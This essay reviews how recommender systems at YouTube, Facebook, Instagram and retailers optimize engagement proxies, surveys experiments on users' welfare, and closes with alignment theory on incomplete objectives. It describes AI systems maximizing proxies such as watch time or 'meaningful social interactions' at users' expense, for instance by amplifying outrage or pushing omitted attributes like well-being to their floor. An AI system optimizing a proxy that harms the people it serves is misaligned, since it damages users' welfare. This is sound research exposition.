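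*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said watch time favored outlandish and offensive videos. In 2015, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid material on home pages and began demoting it. Watch time then rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with leaving the material alone.

That result complicates the usual account of engagement (recorded behavior such as clicks, watch time, comments and return visits). If viewers had been unable to resist the tabloid videos, demoting them should have reduced watch time. The recommender had apparently been making a mistake by its own measure. Perhaps such videos keep people watching today but make them less keen to come back, an effect that data from a single session would not show. More data or a longer time horizon could correct that kind of error.

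YouTube also began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only the time people spend on videos they give four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since few people respond, the company trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings and checks it against ratings kept out of the training data. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the recommender had focused on satisfaction since 2016, using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

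Unlike watch time, surveys can detect regret, but the people who answer a survey about a video have usually chosen to watch it. The researcher Becca Lewis told Bergen and Shaw that loyal fans of extreme channels give them glowing responses, and found more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on one far-right channel's latest videos. Viewers can also organize to give low ratings to a video they want to punish. YouTube itself acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

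In 2019 YouTube therefore limited the recommender's actions as well as revising its score. Human evaluators judged whether videos were misleading or potentially harmful, and YouTube trained software to imitate their judgements and demoted the videos the software classed as "borderline". In the United States, the time people spent watching these videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 percent. The restriction reduced how much the recommender spread these videos, but the fall in watch time doesn't measure whether viewers were better off, which depends on how well the evaluators judged.

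### Rewards over a session

A recommender that predicts the next click estimates the chance that a viewer will click on each video, and the company shows the videos with the highest estimates. A reinforcement-learning recommender instead learns a policy, a rule for choosing videos, that maximizes total reward over a period of time.

Suppose that viewers who see video A watch it for ten minutes and then leave, while those who see video B watch it for six minutes and then watch other videos for another twenty. A recommender that predicts viewing time for the next video ranks A higher, by ten minutes to six, but one that predicts viewing time for the whole session ranks B higher, by twenty-six to ten. Viewers may keep watching after B because it is a good introduction to a subject, or because it stops just before the interesting part.

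Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe such a system at YouTube, which chose among millions of videos. A suggestion that nobody clicked earned no reward. For the others, the engineers added up the rewards from that moment on:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward for the suggestion at step *t*, and *γ* is a number that can reduce the weight of later rewards. The sum covered four to ten hours. Training made a suggestion more likely in proportion to this sum, so a video could get credit for what a viewer did long after it ended.

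The engineers could not let an untrained program experiment freely on real viewers, so they trained it on records of what earlier recommenders had shown. Those records depend on how often the earlier systems showed each item. One of the engineers' simulations has ten items, with rewards from 1 to 10, and an old system that shows the worst items most often. It shows item 1, the worst, 10 times out of 55 and item 10, the best, only once. A program trained on these records without correction learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it. It then picks the best item less than 5 percent of the time, and most often picks the mediocre items 5 and 6.

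The remedy is to weight each record by the chance that the new policy would choose the item, divided by the chance that the old one would. If the new policy would show a video ten times as often as the old one did, the record counts ten times as much. With this correction, the simulated program learns to choose item 10 every time.

The correction removes the bias that the program inherited from the old system, so the program can optimize its reward more effectively. The available items and the reward stay the same, which makes this almost purely a case of stronger optimization. Whether it helps viewers depends on whether the items with the highest reward are also good for them. If they are not, the bias was protecting viewers by making the program less effective at maximizing the reward.

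In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidate videos from outside the old system's favorites, which could help viewers with unusual tastes and little-known uploaders. Total viewing time did not change measurably, but people watched 0.53 percent more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that they enjoyed themselves more. The team then adapted the training to a page of several suggestions instead of one. This raised viewing time by 0.85 percent and slightly reduced the number of videos watched, and the team counted it as an improvement too. Each reading is plausible by itself, but together they show how easily a team can interpret different results as improvements when it has two engagement figures and no direct measure of enjoyment.

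*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that these gains cannot be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. Another test showed a limit to optimization even by YouTube's own measure, viewing time. When the engineers raised the cap on the weight of any single record from about 20 to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52 percent. They suspected that the program was giving too much weight to a few videos that had earned high rewards by luck, which is the regressional effect from Manheim and Garrabrant's list.

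The system also planned less far ahead than the term "reinforcement learning" may suggest. It was one of several programs that proposed videos for a separate model to rank. To keep the calculation stable, the engineers corrected only for the current choice and ignored how a new policy would change the rest of a session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction over several steps. Whether such systems learn to change what their users want is a separate dispute.

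### Autoplay and notifications

YouTube turned on autoplay by default in 2015. Until then, the recommender could only suggest the next video. With autoplay on, the site played the recommender's choice when a video ended, unless the viewer stopped it.

Autoplay added a new way to increase minutes watched. Before autoplay, minutes watched showed that a viewer had chosen to start a video. Afterwards, they could also mean that the viewer had not stopped it or had fallen asleep. As with the pre-ticked box, inaction counted as agreement. The comparison is limited because autoplay costs no money, viewers can see it working and switch it off, and people who are cooking or listening to music may welcome it. The half-and-half test, with autoplay off by default for half the viewers, would separate these effects here too.

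A list affects only people who open the page, but notifications let recommenders interrupt people who were not using the service. If the objective is visits this week, almost any message that brings some people back looks worth sending. But people can switch notifications off, and the service then loses its way of bringing them back.

Zhao's *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest* describes a system that sets how many emails and notifications to send each user of Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures and ideas. The system weighs how likely a given number of messages is to bring someone to the site against how likely it is to make them unsubscribe. Pinterest began using it in 2017, and it sent fewer notifications than the previous method while increasing activity on the site.

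The best number of notifications depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. The figures in this table are invented. The last two columns show the extra visits that notifications bring before a user switches them off.

| Notifications per week | Extra visits per week | Chance of switching off each week | Extra visits in a year | Extra visits with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.2% | 15 | 150 |
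| 3 | 0.60 | 1% | 24 | 60 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 4% | 17 | 19 |

With the same actions and users, a system that maximizes visits this week sends seven notifications, one that looks a year ahead sends three, and one with no time limit sends one. In the invented example of video B, though, a longer horizon could just as well have favored a video that keeps people hooked. A longer horizon helps users when they can penalize bad treatment and the system accounts for the penalty. Even then, it doesn't account for users who find the notifications irritating but never change the setting.

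Instagram instead corrected how it chose whom to notify. A system that sends notifications to the people most likely to click will often choose people who were about to open the app anyway. Suppose a notification raises Anna's chance of opening the app that day from 95 to 96 percent, and Ben's from 10 to 30 percent. Anna is much more likely to respond, but the notification makes a real difference only to Ben. Meta (2022), which owns Instagram, reported that estimating this difference let it send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. The old metric had been a poor guide even to the company's own interests, so fixing it spared users many interruptions without hurting the company.

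Facebook found something similar over a longer period. The blogger exde601e (2023) quotes a company post saying that visits fell when Facebook sent fewer notifications, then gradually recovered and rose above their old level. Facebook would have reached the opposite conclusion from a test that ended after a few weeks. The pressure to send more notifications remains. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes increasing penalties for notifications that are too similar or too close together.

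### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ordered posts in its News Feed, the scrolling page that users see first. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would favor posts from friends and family and posts likely to start conversations. Facebook had argued in *Hard Questions* (2017) that good relationships matter greatly for health and happiness. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but that the time would be more valuable.

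Internal documents describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that staff feared users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, and either could have justified the change.

Earlier ranking may have helped cause the decline. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes a leaked 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking makes it painless to add "friends" people hardly know, because the software hides their dull posts. According to the employee, people then share less because their audience is larger and less intimate. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. The employee also noted that use of Facebook drops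 immediately wherever the company turns ranking off.

The new metric was a points system. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights from an internal note:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment could count as significant if it had at least five words or similar units. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people involved were connected only by belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report slightly different points for invitations but the same points for likes, reactions and comments.

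The company chose these weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and ran experiments to estimate how much extra likes or comments increased people's own posting. The weights therefore combined what users valued with what kept them active. Users said that who interacted with them mattered more than how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare still had at least five times the weight of a like.

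Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a significant comment. Its expected score is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. A post about a local political quarrel has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64. The formula gives a furious comment the same points as a warm one. If the quarrel is among strangers, the multiplier cuts the post's score to 0.19, below that of the photo. But if a friend reshares the post and other friends argue underneath, the points count in full.

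The change had benefits. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful, and those posts were more trustworthy. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz read a 2019 note that lists time in the News Feed among the gains.

But in surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had become worse. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half to 80 percent negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that its most divisive posts spread best.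 He named one about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race.

These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that runs an ugly campaign may want to blame an algorithm for it. But Facebook's researchers found some independent support in November 2018, when they analyzed BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites. Posts with more negative comments also got more clicks on their links. This correlation does not establish how much the 2018 change added to an older problem.

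Facebook had tested three versions of the metric on some of its users before the launch. Such tests can measure how users respond to a different order of posts, but they are badly suited to detecting how publishers will respond. Political parties, for example, had little reason to rewrite their campaigns for a small fraction of their audience, but some rewrote them once the metric applied to everyone.

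The ranking software gained no important new action in 2018 and still put posts in order. Most of the reported harm came from the rewritten metric and from people who adapted their posts to it. Facebook's engineering vice president Lars Backstrom made a similar point when he told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization in some way. He said the company had a team to find and limit such abuses.

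Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president for global affairs, denied in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research, and said that the newspaper had quoted selectively from complex discussions. He did not discuss the weights. A Facebook spokesman said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is true, but it does not answer the narrower complaint that the change made political posts nastier.

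Press coverage of the weights was sometimes misleading too. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* focused on the angry emoji, but Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all the new emojis got the same extra weight. Reason (2021) added that people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times. Facebook had not singled out anger, but its formula gave "angry" the same weight as "love", so a post that infuriated people could rank above one they mildly liked.

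Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points and, in autumn 2020, to zero. According to internal findings covered by Nieman Lab (2021), users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall.

Facebook also gave posts credit for comments and reshares further down a chain of sharing, which was harder to correct. Early tests showed that reducing this credit for political and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Its integrity team then proposed extending the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, reported after a meeting with Zuckerberg that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was the metric that the proposal was meant to correct, yet the change could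 launch only if it did not materially lower that metric.

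## Measured effects on users' welfare, 2015 to 2026

Facebook judged a proposed fix to its metric by how the fix would affect that same metric. Finding out whether users are better off requires a different measure, and each one researchers use has a weakness.

The cheapest way to measure users' welfare is a survey. Researchers can ask people whether they enjoyed a video or want to see more posts like the one they are viewing. Answering usually takes more thought than clicking, but many people don't respond, and those who do may describe the tastes they wish they had.

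Economists often use real payments to measure how much people value a service. They ask people for the smallest payment they would accept to give it up for a month, then draw a price at random. Everyone who asked for that price or less receives it and gives up the service. People do best by answering honestly, because asking for too much may lose them a payment they would have welcomed, and asking for too little may mean giving up the service for less than it is worth to them. But people with a strong habit will also demand a high price, as will people whose friends are all staying, so a high price does not always show that the service makes them better off.

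Impulse has less influence on choices made in advance. If people set a limit on how much they can use an app tomorrow, that suggests they use it more than they want to. However, people also plan diets that would make them miserable, and those who don't notice they have a problem won't set a limit.

Well-being scales measure self-reported happiness, anxiety or depression, and don't depend on what people choose. So much else affects mood that a study needs thousands of participants to detect a small change. Participants also know whether they have given up an app, and may report the improvement they expect. Researchers usually express the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the middle to ahead of about 54 percent of people.

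Studies of shopping mostly estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price. Researchers infer it from what people click on and buy at different prices, so any mistakes in those choices carry over into the estimate. In the imaginary shop, a careless researcher would count the pre-ticked protection plan as a benefit to customers who had overlooked the box.

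In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) warns against treating behavior, preferences and values as interchangeable and recommends combining behavioral records with surveys and direct measures of well-being.

### Product recommendations

Counting clicks exaggerates a recommender's effect. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) give the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. That person might have searched for a hat anyway.

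To isolate the clicks that recommendations caused, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed fairly steady. Suppose a book normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click on a recommendation. One day a television appearance brings 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks. If the extra visitors had no prior interest in the recommended books, the recommendations cause about 3 clicks per 100 visits, or about 3 of the usual 12.

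Sharma and colleagues examined nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people and found 4,774 sudden jumps in traffic to Amazon products. In 4,314 of them, direct visits to the recommended products stayed steady enough to estimate how many clicks the recommendations had caused. Recommendations caused only about a quarter of the clicks they received. Those clicks made up about 30 percent of visits to Amazon's product pages, so recommendations caused roughly 8 percent of visits if the same fraction holds throughout the site. The sample contained too many ebooks and popular products to be sure that it does. An earlier experiment with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site found that recommendations increased page views by a similar amount, 5 to 9 percent.

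Recommendations can still help shoppers by reducing how much they need to search. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) reports a field experiment in which each recommended page that people viewed replaced 0.63 views of category pages and 0.14 views of search results. The recommendations created a surplus equal to 3.8 percent of sales. The retailer received two-thirds of it as revenue, and shoppers gained the rest, a little under 1.3 cents per dollar of sales, by finding lower prices. The University of Florida's *How valuable are online product recommendations to consumers* describes a nine-week study in which the benefit was larger where prices and tastes varied more.

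A retailer could also use its ranking to promote whatever earns it the most. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) studied a large randomized experiment in which an online retailer replaced a list of bestsellers with personalized rankings. Shoppers searched and bought more. Using a model of how people search, the researchers inferred that the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit, but personalization still increased consumer surplus substantially. They suggest that retailers may serve shoppers well to keep them. A longer horizon can protect users from too many notifications in the same way.

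These estimates rely on what people chose, but an experiment at Wayfair, an American furniture retailer, also recorded what shoppers did after their purchases arrived. For two years from January 2020, the company showed personalized rankings to some of 9 million shoppers and bestsellers to the rest. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports that the personalized group was 10 percent less likely to return a purchase and 2.3 percent more likely to buy again in the same category. Few people return furniture without a reason, so this is good evidence that personalization led to better matches. Zuber worked for Wayfair, but the result agrees with those from other retailers.

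Other studies found losses for users. A telecommunications company randomly varied the prices of films and their positions on the television screens of more than 600,000 households. Viewers were less sensitive to the price of films on the left of the screen, where they looked first, so a company could earn more by choosing which films to put there. Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, used these results to simulate a recommender that maximized profit. On average, consumer surplus was 8.44 percent lower than with the recommender that was best for consumers, and for some sets of films it was 28.7 percent lower.

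The profit-maximizing recommender did no worse for viewers than several systems in common use, so whether it was harmful depends on which system it is compared with. The influence of the left-hand positions also weakened during the experiment, apparently because viewers learned to recognize bad films there.

*The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) simulated hotel bookings on Expedia, an online travel agency. With prices held fixed, personalized recommendations increased consumer surplus by 2.3 percent of booking revenue. When hotels could change their prices, personalized recommendations reduced consumer surplus by 5 percent of booking revenue.

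An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A hotel spends $60 on each booking and charges $100. When a booking site shows it to a mixed group of travelers, 100 book. If the hotel raised its price to $110, 30 of them would go elsewhere and its profit would fall from $4,000 to $3,500. The site then personalizes its list and shows the hotel to travelers it suits better, who each get an extra $5 of value from staying there. Only 10 of these 100 would leave at $110, so the hotel raises its price and earns $4,500. The 90 who still book gain $5 from the better match but pay $10 more.

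In Kaye's simulation, hotel profits rose by 4.9 percent and the number of bookings fell by 4.5 percent. Consumers lost almost twice as much as hotels gained. Kaye built the model from Expedia's records of searches and bookings, including data from an experiment that ordered hotels randomly, but did not observe hotels responding to a personalized site. The estimated losses therefore depend on how well the model predicts the prices hotels would set.

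The Wayfair experiment could not have ruled out such losses. If personalization leads sellers to raise prices for everyone, shoppers in both groups pay more, and comparing the groups would not reveal the increase. Facebook's tests on a small share of its users had the same weakness, because political parties adapted only after the launch. In a study of sellers who set prices by algorithm, Carnegie Mellon University researchers found that personalized rankings may fail to benefit consumers even when everyone is charged the same price.

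### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

Experiments on social media have often paid people to stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly assigned those who had asked for less than $102 to either a group that was paid to deactivate or a control group that kept using Facebook.

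People who were paid to deactivate Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. Their scores on a well-being index rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the Facebook app about a fifth less than the control group.

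People wanted about $100 to give up Facebook, though they were slightly happier without it. The price may partly reflect habit, or the messages and invitations they would miss. Facebook may also give people things they value that don't make them happier, such as news. After a month away, people asked for less to stay away longer, which suggests that some had overestimated how much they would miss it. The experiment left out people who asked for more than $102, so the result may not apply to them.

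*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. The treatment groups deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the control groups for only the first of those weeks. Relative to the control groups, an index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook treatment group and by 0.041 in the Instagram treatment group. The gains seemed to come mainly from Facebook users over 35 and from women under 25 on Instagram, but these subgroup findings are exploratory and less certain than the averages.

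These improvements are small, and they came from giving up the service altogether. Lerman notes that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health, although reviews consistently find that the two are correlated. The deactivation experiments provide evidence of modest harm on average, but they don't rule out serious harm to a few people or benefits to others.

### Self-control and longer sessions

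People who use an app more than they want to should use it less when they can limit their use in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2022) with about 2,000 Android users in the United States. They gave a random group an app for setting daily limits on other apps, but did not pay anyone to set one. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people could not raise it in a moment of temptation. Over twelve weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, a fall of 16 percent.

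The researchers also paid another randomly chosen group to use these apps less for about three weeks. The group still used them less after the payments stopped, which is evidence of habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model to both results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 16 percent comes from directly comparing randomly chosen groups.

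Users' self-control problems can mislead even a company that only wants to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looks at one item after another. An item the user wants is worth *v* on average, and each item takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the user still wants more with probability *q*. Once the user has had enough, further items are worth nothing. But each item also has a probability *p* of appealing to impulse, in which case the user goes straight to the next one without deciding whether to stop. They call *p* "moreishness".

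A session therefore has two parts. The user wants the first part, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and yields *v* − *W* per item. The second part is an unwanted tail of *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs the user *W*. Adding the two gives:

Welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The table uses invented values of *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

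| Moreishness (*p*) | Average items viewed | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

As moreishness rises, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them, until the user suddenly quits. The longest possible session has 20 items, when *p* is 10/11, and leaves the user with zero welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user no better off than staying away.

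A session of 20 items can also be very good for the user. If *p* is zero and *q* rises to 0.95, the average session is again 20 items, but welfare is 20. A company that records only session length can't tell these two cases apart.

Whether engagement is a safe proxy in this model depends on what the company can change. If it can raise only *q*, which makes people want more of its content, maximizing session length also maximizes welfare. If it then gains a way to raise *p*, pursuing the same objective can reduce users' welfare from 10 to zero. This is a shifted optimum, like the one in the imaginary shop. Kleinberg and colleagues say that features such as autoplay also fit their model, but the effects depend on the content.

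Making content more moreish doesn't always make users worse off. Suppose gripping videos also tend to be better, so that *v* rises by 0.4 × *p*. Welfare then rises from 10 to 11 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. The longest session, at a *p* of about 0.93, lasts nearly 24 items and again leaves the user with no net benefit. A company that raised *p* from 0 and tracked engagement would help its users at first, but the engagement trend would not change when it began to harm them.

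The model treats the user's reflective judgement as correct and impulses as mistakes, which is a choice about what welfare means. It also assumes that people know their average gain from a visit and stay away if it is negative. Under that assumption, paying people to leave could never make them better off, which is hard to reconcile with the deactivation experiments. One explanation is that people open apps on impulse as well as staying on them too long. Another is that they misjudge themselves, and *Digital Addiction* found that its participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

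Users might try to correct a recommender by refusing tempting items. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out what this would take. If a tempting video holds a user for 20 minutes on average, and a more rewarding one that the user always accepts holds them for 5, a recommender that maximizes time will offer the tempting one unless the user refuses it more than three-quarters of the time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali shows that a button for signalling disinterest can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance.

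### Comparing feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether people would prefer a different ranking, which deactivation can't show. In February 2023, for each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed that Twitter ranked by predicted engagement and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

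The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

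Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking to those in the chronological feed. But they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets, and the engagement feed contained more hostility towards their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. By their own account, users got only a small benefit from that extra time.

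Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and made readers happier, which suggests that asking people what they want can improve on predicting what they will do. But while the feed had fewer attacks on the user's own political side, it had about as many attacks on opponents as before, and it showed fewer tweets from the other side. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without increasing users' exposure to their own side.

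The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had selected, so a company choosing from millions of tweets might do better or worse. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, though they might normally have scrolled past most of them.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment conducted during the 2020 election. From a sample of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, the researchers gave random groups a chronological feed for three months. These groups spent much less time on the services. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant change in political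 polarization or knowledge.

This null result weakens the claim that engagement ranking polarizes users over a few months. Lerman, for example, argues that the amplification of hostility is the mechanism behind growing polarization. The result is consistent with the findings of Milli and colleagues, who asked how people felt immediately after each tweet. They point out that the 2020 experiment could not test whether ranking changes what everyone posts, and Facebook's experience in 2018 suggests that it can.

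Two later experiments did find political effects. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or contempt for democracy. Moving these posts down made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people feel about 2 points colder. Because the experiment targeted these posts and left the rest of the service in place, it shows their effect more clearly than switching users to a chronological feed does.

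In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. People who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was turned off. This may help explain the null result from 2020, since that experiment only turned an algorithm off.

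The political experiments are most relevant to welfare where researchers also asked people what they wanted to see or how they felt, because moving towards or away from a conservative position is not itself a loss of welfare.

### What the experiments varied

None of these studies varied only the number of actions available to the system. Deactivating Facebook removes the ranking algorithm, the notifications, the advertisements and the friends, so the gain of 0.09 standard deviations could come from losing any of them, or from having an extra free hour a day. The ranking experiments are more specific, but they changed the order of posts and left the system's other actions unchanged. The experiments on personalized shopping also left the other actions unchanged.

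The sign-up experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz came closer to measuring users' welfare, because it varied how hard it was to refuse. But it measured how many people accepted, and StubHub's test of showing fees late in checkout measured spending and purchases, so neither measured welfare directly.

A video service could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning viewers to two recommenders, both trained to maximize minutes watched. One could only list videos, while the other could also start them without a click. The service would then compare the two groups' well-being and ask viewers how much they would need to be paid to give up the service for a month. Repeating the test with recommenders trained on satisfaction ratings would show whether changing the objective makes autoplay safer.

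Such an experiment would have to be very large to detect a change in mood. Giving up Instagram entirely improved mood by 0.041 standard deviations, so the effect of a single feature is probably smaller. Researchers would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations at the usual significance level. Academics came close to that scale in 2020, but only because Meta worked with them.

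## Alignment theory on incomplete objectives and wider choice, 2019 to 2026

Without an experiment like that, theory and tests in simulated worlds are the best guide to how new actions affect users. Most of this work comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built the field's best-known model of the problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which analyzes when optimizing an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off.

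### A proxy that leaves things out

In the model, the state of the world *s* is a list of attributes, and people's utility *U*(*s*) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost function *C* also rises with every attribute. This limit plays the same role as the banker's working day in the multitask model. Each attribute *k* also can't fall below a floor *b*ₖ. The proxy rises with some attributes and doesn't depend on the others, and the system keeps changing the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

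Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles at a state *z*, every attribute *k* that the proxy omits is at its floor, so *z*ₖ = *b*ₖ. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one that the proxy includes, so the process could not have settled there.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (*A*), quality of engagement (*B*), diversity of content (*C*) and community well-being (*D*). Utility is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*, and the sum of their squares is capped at 100 to represent limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers use *A* + *B* as the proxy. In the original example, the system can change all four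 attributes from the start. The adaptation below gives it control of *C* and *D* only later, to isolate the effect of the wider choice.

At first, *C* and *D* are fixed at 5. Their squares use up 50 of the 100, and the system maximizes the proxy by setting *A* and *B* to 5 as well. The proxy is then 10 and utility is 20. Although the proxy ignores *C* and *D*, this is the highest utility possible, because a given sum of squares yields the largest total when all four attributes are equal.

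The developers then let the system change *C* and *D* too, but not below 0. It drops both to 0 and raises *A* and *B* to about 7.07 each. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, and utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

The table shows what happens with other floors.

| Floor for *C* and *D* | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
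| 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Lowering the floor on diversity and well-being from 5 to 4 raises the proxy by 1.7 and leaves people 0.3 worse off. Lowering it from 1 to 0 raises the proxy by 0.1 and leaves people 1.9 worse off. A floor of 3 would preserve two-thirds of the gain in the proxy and prevent four-fifths of the harm.

### How far the omitted attributes can fall

In this example, floors below zero would make no difference, because a negative number also has a positive square and so uses up resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers worlds in which lowering an attribute always frees something. It links two statements:

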